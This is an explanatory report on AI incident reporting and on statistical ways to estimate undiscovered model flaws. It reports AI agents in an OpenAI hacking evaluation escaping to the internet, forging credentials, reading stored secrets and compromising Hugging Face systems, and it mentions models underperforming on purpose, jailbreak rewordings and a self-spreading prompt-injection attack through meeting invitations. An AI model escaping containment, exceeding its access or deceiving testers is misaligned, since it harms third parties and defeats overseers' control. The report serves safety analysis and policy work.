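| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has gained administrator control of an internal service, and take it offline |
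| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

OpenAI disclosed the incident two days after the alert that led to its discovery, which is fast compared with any of the legal deadlines. But that alert came 22 days after the June alert and nearly eight weeks after staff first saw agents on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the June decision to let the run continue. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

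Responders took many of the right steps in early July. They preserved the compromised storage, revoked credentials, blocked the weakness they had found and reported it to the supplier. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were, and the evaluations resumed two days later. The repair had closed one route out, but the agents were still inclined to look for others, and by 8 July they were on the internet again.

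Speed mattered on 19 July as well. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The evaluation had no customers, so pausing it at the first alert would have caused little disruption.

OpenAI has since begun to define which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. It is also clarifying who may pause a run and who approves its restart. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident independently. However, OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the decision to continue.

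Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's authorities concluded the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's first three categories of reportable incident clearly don't fit, because OpenAI's account describes no deaths, injuries or damage on the scale of $1 billion. The fourth is debatable. The agents forged credentials on OpenAI's own systems, which might count as deceiving the developer. The evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, though not necessarily hacking of OpenAI. The incident would also have to demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

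The incident was not reportable under SB 53 because it did not meet the harm threshold. Its internal setting did not exclude it, since the law expressly anticipates reports about internal use. New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines would not have helped if their definitions also excluded the incident.

In the EU, Article 73 would not have applied because the models were not high-risk systems on the market. The rules for general-purpose models are a closer fit, since the code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches. But an unreleased research model caused most of the damage, and it is less clear how far those rules apply before a model goes on the market.

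Authorities can still investigate an incident even if nobody was required to report it. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. They could do this only because the incident was already public.

### Whether to require reports of near misses

The intrusion at Hugging Face caused harm, but the earlier escapes to the internet were closer to near misses. Whether providers should have to report such events is one of the main disputes in this area.

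The main argument for reporting is that near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Suppose, for example, that a failure causes harm once in every 50 occurrences. An authority that receives reports only of harm will learn of the failure after 50 occurrences on average, while one that also receives reports of near misses could learn of it after the first and warn other providers. Such a warning would have been useful in 2026, because after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

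Aviation is a somewhat encouraging precedent. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation staff in the US have been able to report unsafe events confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports promptly. But reporting is voluntary and depends on people trusting that their reports won't be used against them.

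One objection to requiring reports of failures that could have caused harm is that there might be too many of them. If Anthropic had to report every time Mythos 5.1 worked around a filter or permission check, officials might overlook the few cases that mattered. Such failures are also hard to define, because almost any blocked request could have caused harm in some imaginable situation.

Mandatory reporting could also discourage providers from looking for failures. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will find more near misses than one that searches none, and so may look less safe. Its reports could become evidence in lawsuits. They may also describe weaknesses that have not been fixed, which would make the authority's database attractive to attackers.

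These objections count more against reporting everything than against reporting the most serious cases. SB 53 already follows this principle, because its fourth category requires no injury. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring reports within 72 hours of certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a critical failure of controls. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to Pho, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

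A workable rule might require an individual report whenever a model gets past a safeguard and reaches systems outside the provider's control without permission. Providers could report less serious events as quarterly totals. Large developers in California already send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state, normally every three months, and could submit the totals the same way.

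If this rule had applied to OpenAI with a 72-hour deadline, the company would have filed a report around 29 May, about six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. The alert of 27 June, which concerned activity inside OpenAI's research environment, would have gone into the quarterly total. But the May report would have depended on the team that saw the agents online telling whoever was responsible for filing it, which a legal duty to report can't guarantee.

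### California's proposals

On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for stronger AI laws, which Newsom had ordered in September. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should:

- expand the reporting of safety incidents;
- set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use;
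- require companies to have independently verified plans for containing dangerous models and shutting them down;
- gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- gain the power to limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI without human input.

None of this is law yet. The shutdown power would face the same difficulty as a voluntary withdrawal, since hospitals or banks might depend on the model. Verified plans could reduce this problem if they required companies to prepare replacements for essential users. A shutdown order would also have little effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

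The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) presents a selection of supportive reactions. Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI says the incident-reporting proposals are very close to what Bullock would have recommended, but that much depends on the details of the legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promises to work with the legislature from January on "full incident reporting" and shutdown authority.

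*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published eight days before the recommendations, concentrates on making the existing law work. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safety practices and disclosing information that the government can check. It argues that California must ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and that early decisions about how to triage this information will shape the system for years. Several contributors have since taken jobs on different sides of that system, including at Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

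The Hugging Face incident shows a weakness in this approach. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries based on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The state decided that the Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify, so the first summary could leave out the best-known AI incident of the year. If the law is meant to gather evidence about risks, it should cover an event that led other companies to examine their own tests and California to reconsider its rules.

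## Estimating how much remains undiscovered

Incident reports and failure-mode registers cover only what somebody has noticed. Providers can use these records and their test results to estimate what they have missed. Four statistical methods can help, and they estimate different things. The worked examples below use invented figures.

| Method | Evidence it uses | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
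| Zero-failure bound | Tests in which a failure never happened | The highest rate at which the failure could plausibly still happen |
| Good–Turing | Observed failures, sorted into kinds | The chance that the next failure is of a new kind |
| Capture–recapture | Flaws from two separate searches | The total number of flaws, including those that neither search found |
| Tail extrapolation | How close each test came to a failure | The worst result among a much larger number of uses |

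### When no test fails

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each use, and a provider runs *n* independent tests. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At 90% confidence the number would be 2.3, so *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing trained control policies, can use about 45 runs without a failure to show that a policy's failure rate is below 5%.

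If a million tests find no failures, the upper bound is 3 failures per million uses, because at any higher rate there would have been less than a 5% chance of finding none. If people use the model a billion times a day, that bound allows up to 3,000 failures a day, though the true number could be zero. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the provider would need three billion tests without a failure.

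A single failure raises the bound only from 3 to about 4.7 per million, and two raise it to 6.3. A provider therefore gains little by dismissing one odd result as a fluke, and may lose its only example of a real flaw.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to sets of harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that failed 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure that common. It is almost no evidence against a rare failure, because a model that failed once in 10,000 requests would still pass 95% of the time.

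The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, but testers often write many versions of the same prompt. A common correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of versions of each prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. With an average of 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, a million tests are equivalent to only about 294,000 independent ones. The bound rises from 3 to about 10 per million, or 10,000 failures a day. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modeling the correlation itself for formal reporting.

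Providers also need to state what they counted. For its Claude 2 card, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that 4 prompts drew an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that a reader can estimate the share of prompts that can draw such an answer, but not the share of answers that are more harmful than a refusal.

A provider can learn more from each test by making failures artificially common and then correcting for it, a technique called importance sampling. Angell and colleagues altered the internal signals of small open models to make them less safe, sampled answers from the altered models, and gave each answer a weight:

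estimated rate = average of (original probability ÷ altered probability), counting harmless answers as 0.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered one gives it once in 10. Each harmful answer from the altered model then counts as one-thousandth of an answer. If 50 of its 500 samples are harmful, the estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful answer. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

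The technique requires access to the model's weights, and the altered model has to fail in all the ways the original can. If the altered model rarely produces one of these failures, the estimate can become very unstable or collapse, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains. A related approach searches for inputs that trigger a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this approach often finds no such inputs for the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero.

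### Failures of a new kind

The zero-failure bound applies to a failure that testers have defined. The Good–Turing method estimates how often a provider will encounter failures that fit none of its existing categories. I. J. Good published it in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The formula is

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of failures.

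Kinds of failure that have appeared only once could easily not have appeared yet. If there are many of them, there are probably many others that are about as rare and haven't appeared yet.

Suppose staff have sorted 500 of Alder's failures into failure modes, and 40 of those modes have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 40 ÷ 500, or 8%. If Alder fails 1,000 times a week, about 80 failures in the coming week will be of kinds that aren't yet in the register. The method doesn't estimate how many new kinds there are or how serious they will be, so the 80 failures could all be misspelled names, or one could be a leaked payroll file.

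The estimate also has a margin of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical guarantee for *N* independent samples. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) ÷ *N*).

For 500 failures and 95% confidence, this is 23 percentage points, so the guarantee only puts the true chance below 31%. The guarantee has to cover the worst possible case, and the error is usually much smaller. If 15 other modes had appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation would give a range of about 5% to 11%.

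Repeated reports of one event can make the estimate too low. If a single outage caused 200 of the 500 failures, all of the same kind, the estimate for ordinary days should be 40 ÷ 300, or about 13%.

The result depends even more on what staff count as a kind. The estimate would be 100% if they gave every failure its own category and zero if they used a single category. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) compares three published classifications of language model errors, which sort roughly 10,000 to 300,000 failures into between 8 and 20 categories. Hardly any category that broad would contain just one failure, so the Good–Turing estimate would be close to zero however many surprises remained. It is better to base the estimate on a register that puts failures in separate categories when developers can fix them separately.

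The same paper proposes a simple check. Staff take random samples of increasing size from the 500 recorded failures of one deployment and plot how many kinds of failure each sample contains. If the curve is still rising steeply when the sample includes all 500, the register is far from complete.

### Two searches and their overlap

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used this method, capture–recapture, since 1992 to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed. If two searches find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> flaws, with *m* in common, then

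estimated total = *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> ÷ *m*.

Suppose one red team finds 30 flaws in Alder and another finds 40, including 12 that the first team also found. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all the flaws, the total is 100. Together the teams have found 30 + 40 − 12 = 58, which leaves 42 undiscovered.

With numbers this small, the estimate is imprecise. Chapman's formula, (*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1)(*n*<sub>2</sub> + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1, corrects a slight bias and gives a total of 97. The 95% interval runs from about 65 to 129, so the number of unseen flaws could be from about 7 to 71. The estimate also depends on how accurately staff match the two lists. If they overlook 3 of the 12 matches, the simple formula gives 133 flaws instead of 100. If they wrongly treat 3 other pairs as matches, it gives 80.

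The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are about equally easy to find. Red teams that start from the same published jailbreaks tend to find the same flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. If Alder had another 1,000 flaws that appeared only in Hungarian, and neither team spoke Hungarian, the estimate would still be 100.

Teams that divide the work between them cause the opposite error. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes two programs that extracted citations from the same material, one by label and the other by name. Because a citation needed only a label or a name, the programs found few citations in common, which inflated the estimated total.

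Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested how much independence matters. Theodoro estimated how many of AI agents' actions were missing from every log, in an experiment where he or she knew the true number. One estimate combined two activity logs with a record of the system's final state. Its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting them all as misses would lower the success rate to 90%.

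An estimate from the two activity logs alone was right in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages had removed records from both. In a separate simulation, actions that the final-state record couldn't show were missing from the logs slightly more often than other actions. When their loss rate was a fifth higher, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. The interval was barely wider than before, so someone who saw only the estimate would have had no warning.

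Theodoro counted actions rather than flaws, but the result suggests that a second red team with the same tools would add little to a provider's search. It would be better to compare the first team's findings with users' complaints, since users come across flaws in a different way. The comparison would still miss flaws that neither group can recognise.

### From the worst test results to deployment

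Capture–recapture and Good–Turing can be used only once testing has found some failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that uses the randomness in a model's answers and can work before any test has produced a failure.

1. For each test prompt, estimate the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
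2. Convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n* to forecast the highest score among *n* prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. It shows that the highest values from many different distributions follow one of a few patterns, and Jones and colleagues argue that the pattern that produces a straight line suits language models.

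Suppose a provider tests 1,000 prompts. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in 1,000,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, the line here goes through only these two points.

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (from the tests) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (from the tests) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
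| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

As powers of ten, the probabilities are 10<sup>−6</sup>, 10<sup>−4</sup>, 10<sup>−2.67</sup> and so on, with the exponent shrinking by a third at each step. If the provider had sampled one answer per prompt, it would almost certainly have seen no failure. Yet the forecast is that a million prompts will include one that fails about once in 15 attempts. But the forecast is sensitive to individual results. If the highest probability in the tests had been 1 in 20,000, the forecast failure rate would be 1 in 38 instead of 1 in 15.

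Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used the results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and this rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

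A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean 1 in 100. In most of these experiments, the team also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that directly, but a model can give the same dangerous advice in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one-half.

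*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later found a more serious weakness. It tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the chance that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models tested. The paper identifies two main ways this can happen. The true pattern may curve upwards where the method assumes a straight line, or real use may include a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. No forecasting method can fix the second problem if the common prompts contain no information about the rare ones.

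Schwarzer and Niekum therefore suggest training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. This cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They tried this only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They acknowledge that a model trained to improve a risk score may do so without becoming safer. They checked for this in the password game by sampling longer answers and found no leaks.

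Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful answer, rather than one particular harmful sentence. Their forecasts for unseen requests were accurate, but they used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the other 70%. The predicted group was only slightly more than twice the size of the sample, whereas a billion uses in a day is 1,000 times as many as a million tests.

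### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Rules for civil aircraft require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that nobody can show by testing that complex software is this reliable, even if it is.

They considered a program that has run for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failing, and an observer who starts with no opinion about its failure rate. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the chance that the program runs for a further time *t* without failing is

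*t*<sub>0</sub> ÷ (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. To have a 50% chance of a billion more hours without a failure, an observer would first have to see a billion, which would take about 114,000 years. The same formula applies if *t* counts uses. After a million tests without a failure, the chance of no failures in a day with a billion uses is about 0.1%.

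Littlewood and Strigini argue that no other way of representing ignorance would close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They also examine other kinds of evidence and find that each helps only a little. For example, if all ten systems built with a company's methods were reliable enough, the chance that the next one will be too is (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 92%. A separately written backup program helps less than one might hope, because both programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

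AI providers have one advantage over aircraft makers because a popular model accumulates use very quickly. A day with a billion uses provides as much exposure as a thousand rounds of a million tests. But a day without a *detected* failure is weaker evidence than a day without a failure. If monitoring catches one failure in ten, the upper bound on the failure rate after such a day is 3 ÷ (10<sup>9</sup> × 0.1), or 3 per 100 million, which still allows 30 failures a day. This evidence also arrives only after people have been exposed to the risk, which may be acceptable for a badly worded meeting title but not for a failure that could kill people.

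### Adding evidence from before the tests

Observers usually have some opinion about how often a system fails before they test it. The provider, for example, may know how earlier versions performed or how a safeguard works. Bayesian statistics can combine such prior evidence with test results, but it normally requires assigning a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify those probabilities in detail.

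Conservative Bayesian methods need only a partial statement of prior belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Many prior distributions fit that belief. The method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion, so the assessor can't be accused of choosing convenient assumptions.

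Suppose Alder's provider wants to show that a failure happens at most once in a million uses. Before testing, it is 80% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10 million. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly 1 in 10 million if the provider is right and just above 1 in a million if it is wrong. After *n* clean tests, its confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> ÷ [θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>],

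where θ is the prior confidence (0.8), ε is the lower rate (10<sup>−7</sup>) and *r* is the rate in the claim (10<sup>−6</sup>). The provider reaches 95% confidence after about 1.7 million clean tests, compared with 3 million for the zero-failure bound. If its prior confidence were 90%, it would need only about 830,000.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that a strong enough prior can make the necessary testing feasible for autonomous vehicles, but the prior is hard to justify. If the evidence about Alder supported only 50% prior confidence, the same 1.7 million tests would give 83% confidence in the claim instead of 95%. Littlewood and Strigini had made a similar point about reliability targets far beyond what anyone can test. An observer who tests a program for a thousand hours and concludes that it will typically run for a million without failing must essentially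 have believed this already. Conservative methods also depend on a prior belief, but they require the provider to state it, so that others can challenge it.

Newer versions of the method allow for systems that change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes ways to use a vehicle's record from before an update, and to release a system in stages so that each stage provides evidence for the next. Staged release suits AI models well. Using the old record is harder to justify, because some of these methods assume that the update improved the system, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, did not.

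### Where the assumptions fail for AI

Attackers choose their prompts deliberately. Any feasible random test will miss a jailbreak that turns up once in a trillion random prompts, but if somebody posts it online, 10,000 people can use it the same day. Its frequency then depends on how many people want to use it, which no test of the model can measure.

Skilled red teams imitate attackers, but they produce far fewer independent trials than attempts. Kaur explains that an expert who makes 500 attempts, each adapted to the previous answer, has completed one trial. If 20 experts working separately all fail to break a model, the upper bound on the chance that another similar expert would succeed is 14%. Treating their 10,000 attempts as independent would give a bound of 0.03%, which is more than 400 times too low.

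A failed attack is also weak evidence if the method wouldn't have worked on a vulnerable model. Kaur recommends trying the method on a model known to have the flaw. Suppose a red team's method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If it instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure lowers the odds only by a factor of 1.5. A high success rate against unsafe models therefore isn't enough to make a method a good test.

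Search methods can also share blind spots that nobody notices until someone tries a different method. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) took safety rules derived from existing benchmarks for AI agents and measured how many newly generated cases they failed to cover. For an email agent running on GPT-4o-mini, the rules missed 31.8% of cases from a simple generator and 56.4% of cases from the paper's more systematic one. The agent was the same in both tests, so the apparent size of the gap depended on the generator.

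Even honest random tests may not resemble real use. Kaur compared two test sets of harmful requests with 9,089 queries from real users and found that the test prompts were over three times more similar to one another than to the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the test prompts could still resemble real attacks. But without some reason to think that test results carry over, a test that finds no failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate in real use.

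Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of 25 rewordings. Testing only the original wording would have made the model look very safe, even with millions of samples.

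A large test can also include few relevant cases. Suppose Alder passes a million tests, but only 1,000 of them involve sensitive meetings. The upper bound on the disclosure rate for sensitive meetings is 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%, rather than 3 per million. With 20,000 such entries a week, that allows up to 60 disclosures a week. If a deployer then connects Alder to its personnel files, the tests don't cover the new use, and neither does a Good–Turing estimate based on the old failures.

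Updates reduce the evidence further. If a provider spreads a million clean tests evenly over four versions, it has only 250,000 for the current one, and the bound rises from 3 per million to 12. It can pool the results only if it has good reason to believe the versions behave alike. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops statistical guarantees for AI agents, warns that such guarantees depend on assumptions that audits don't test. Changing those assumptions can substantially change the number of attempts for which an agent counts as safe.

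### Little use in red teaming so far

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 apply these methods to red teaming. Kaur applies the zero-failure bound, and *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses it to decide how many runs it needs to test AI agents on computer networks. Showing that agents cause damage in fewer than 1% of runs takes a few hundred runs without damage for each combination tested. Tail extrapolation has its own small literature, which began with Jones and colleagues.

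There seems to be even less work on the other two methods. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a version of Good–Turing, but to estimate how much a language model knows beyond what it has shown, not how many flaws it has. Theodoro cites a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima that uses capture–recapture to estimate what language models miss when they check web applications for security problems, so the flaws it estimates are in the applications, not the models.

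Providers rarely publish the figures that outsiders would need to do the calculations. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about frontier models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the results of similar prompts were correlated.

A provider can at least check its estimates against later failures. If Alder's 8% figure is right, about 40 of the next 500 failures should be of kinds that aren't in today's register. If 90 are, either the estimate was wrong or people have started to use Alder differently. Either would be a good reason to look for new failures before relying on the register again.

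## Arguing that undiscovered flaws will not cause a catastrophe

If about 8% of Alder's next failures will be of new kinds, its provider can't honestly claim that the assistant has no undiscovered flaws. The provider may still be able to argue that none of those flaws will cause a particular disaster. That claim is much narrower and can be true of a model with thousands of flaws.

Such an argument usually takes the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites the standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Safety cases have since spread to machine-learning systems in cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

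Two papers from 2024 adapted safety cases to frontier models. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions in which the case holds). *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sorts arguments by the reason they give for expecting no catastrophe: the model is unable to cause one, outside measures would prevent it, the model is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers vouch for the model's safety.

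Alder can illustrate the parts. Dana Okafor found that strangers could hide instructions in a meeting invitation. A worse attack would make Alder forward the instructions to the user's contacts and then delete the user's files, spreading the damage from company to company. In 2024, researchers demonstrated a self-spreading attack on AI email assistants in a test environment. The details below are invented.

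| Part | Alder's safety case |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the next six months, no flaw in Alder, known or unknown, will let hidden instructions destroy files at more than 1,000 companies |
| Scope | Alder 4.1 on the provider's own servers, with at most 5,000 customers |
| Argument | The attack would have to get past two safeguards at one company after another, and the provider would stop it within 12 hours |
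| Evidence | Red-team results, drills with planted attacks, deployers' permission settings |
| Doubts | The safeguards may share a weakness; the attack may start on a holiday weekend |

Engineers call such a doubt a defeater, a specific reason the claim could be false even if all the evidence is accurate. The provider needs to know what any flaw would have to do to cause this harm and why that would fail, but it doesn't need to know what the undiscovered flaw is.

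The claim also needs a number, because nobody can refute a statement like "the risk is acceptable". Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate. They also found that thresholds often use words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

Five kinds of support can help show that undiscovered flaws will not cause a catastrophe. Trustworthiness is not one of them because calling an AI trustworthy means saying it lacks one particular flaw, a tendency to cause harm. That makes trustworthiness the hardest argument to establish when the concern is flaws that testers have missed.

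### The model can't cause the harm

If Alder has no permission to delete files, no flaw in the model can make it delete any. Only a flaw in the permission system could. This argument is strong because a provider can inspect and test a permission system much more thoroughly than a model's weights.

The argument is weaker when it depends on the model's lack of skill. Testers may not have found the right way to prompt the model, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. A deployer may also give it a new tool that supplies the missing ability. To make this argument, the provider needs tests in which experts tried hard to get the model's best performance, with good tools and plenty of attempts. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a safety case for a model released today could still rely on this argument, because companies' existing frameworks already imply it.

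Even a sound argument of this kind becomes outdated as models improve. METR noted in a June 2026 progress report that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, in tasks that would take people weeks. Better behaviour does not fully offset the risk from greater ability. In April, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned released model, but judged in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that the risk was higher than for earlier models. The model was far more capable, and Anthropic noted that people let it act more autonomously.

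### Several safeguards would have to fail together

Suppose that Alder has a filter for hidden instructions and also asks users to approve messages to outsiders. Each safeguard fails to stop 1% of attacks. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, of attacks. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats the other one too, the figure is

(0.1 × 1%) + (0.9 × 1%)<sup>2</sup> = 0.1% + 0.0081% ≈ 0.11%.

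In 10,000 attacks, that means about 11 successes instead of one. Reliability engineers have used this simple calculation, the beta-factor model, since the 1970s. The model also shows that another safeguard may add little protection.

| Safeguards, each failing 1% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.11% |
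| Three | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

Adding a third safeguard with the same shared weakness reduces successful attacks by only about 7%. Cutting the shared portion of failures from a tenth to a hundredth would do much more, lowering the attack success rate against two safeguards from 0.11% to 0.02%.

The evidence therefore has to include tests of the safeguards together. An efficient test starts with attacks that have already got past the filter. Of these, 1% should also get past the approval step if the safeguards are independent, compared with nearly 11% if they have the shared cause. If the provider tries 27 such attacks and the approval step stops them all, the provider can reject the higher figure with 95% confidence. That result applies only to attacks like the ones tested, and a real attacker will look for the shared weakness.

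Shared causes of failure can be technical or organisational. A filter built from the same model as the assistant may misread the same sentence, or one setting may disable everything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse. Contractors are presumably less dangerous than anonymous users, but no test of how well the filters work could have revealed that they were off. Anthropic disclosed this lapse and another in the same document. In the second, according to AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. A safety case needs evidence that each safeguard is running on all the traffic it covers.

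### The provider would repair the flaw before the harm grew

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which Clymer and colleagues published in 2025, works through this argument for a hypothetical provider whose AI assistant could help people do something dangerous:

1. A red team measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards.
2. The provider puts the result into an "uplift model", which estimates how far that effort would deter people from misusing the assistant and how much risk remains.
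3. The red team keeps working after release, so the estimate changes when new ways around the safeguards appear.
4. The provider responds quickly if the estimated risk rises towards its limit.

This case allows for undiscovered jailbreaks, but it depends on the provider noticing and blocking them before many people can use them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 people a year would try to cause serious harm with the assistant, and 20 would succeed if it had no safeguards. Getting past the safeguards takes so much work that only one succeeds. If someone then publishes an easy jailbreak, the rate returns to 20 a year. The expected number of successes rises by about 1.6 if the provider takes a month to block the jailbreak, and by about 0.16 if it takes three days. These results depend heavily on how many people would try and how soon they would give up, both of which are hard to measure.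 The red team may also be less skilled or less patient than the attackers.

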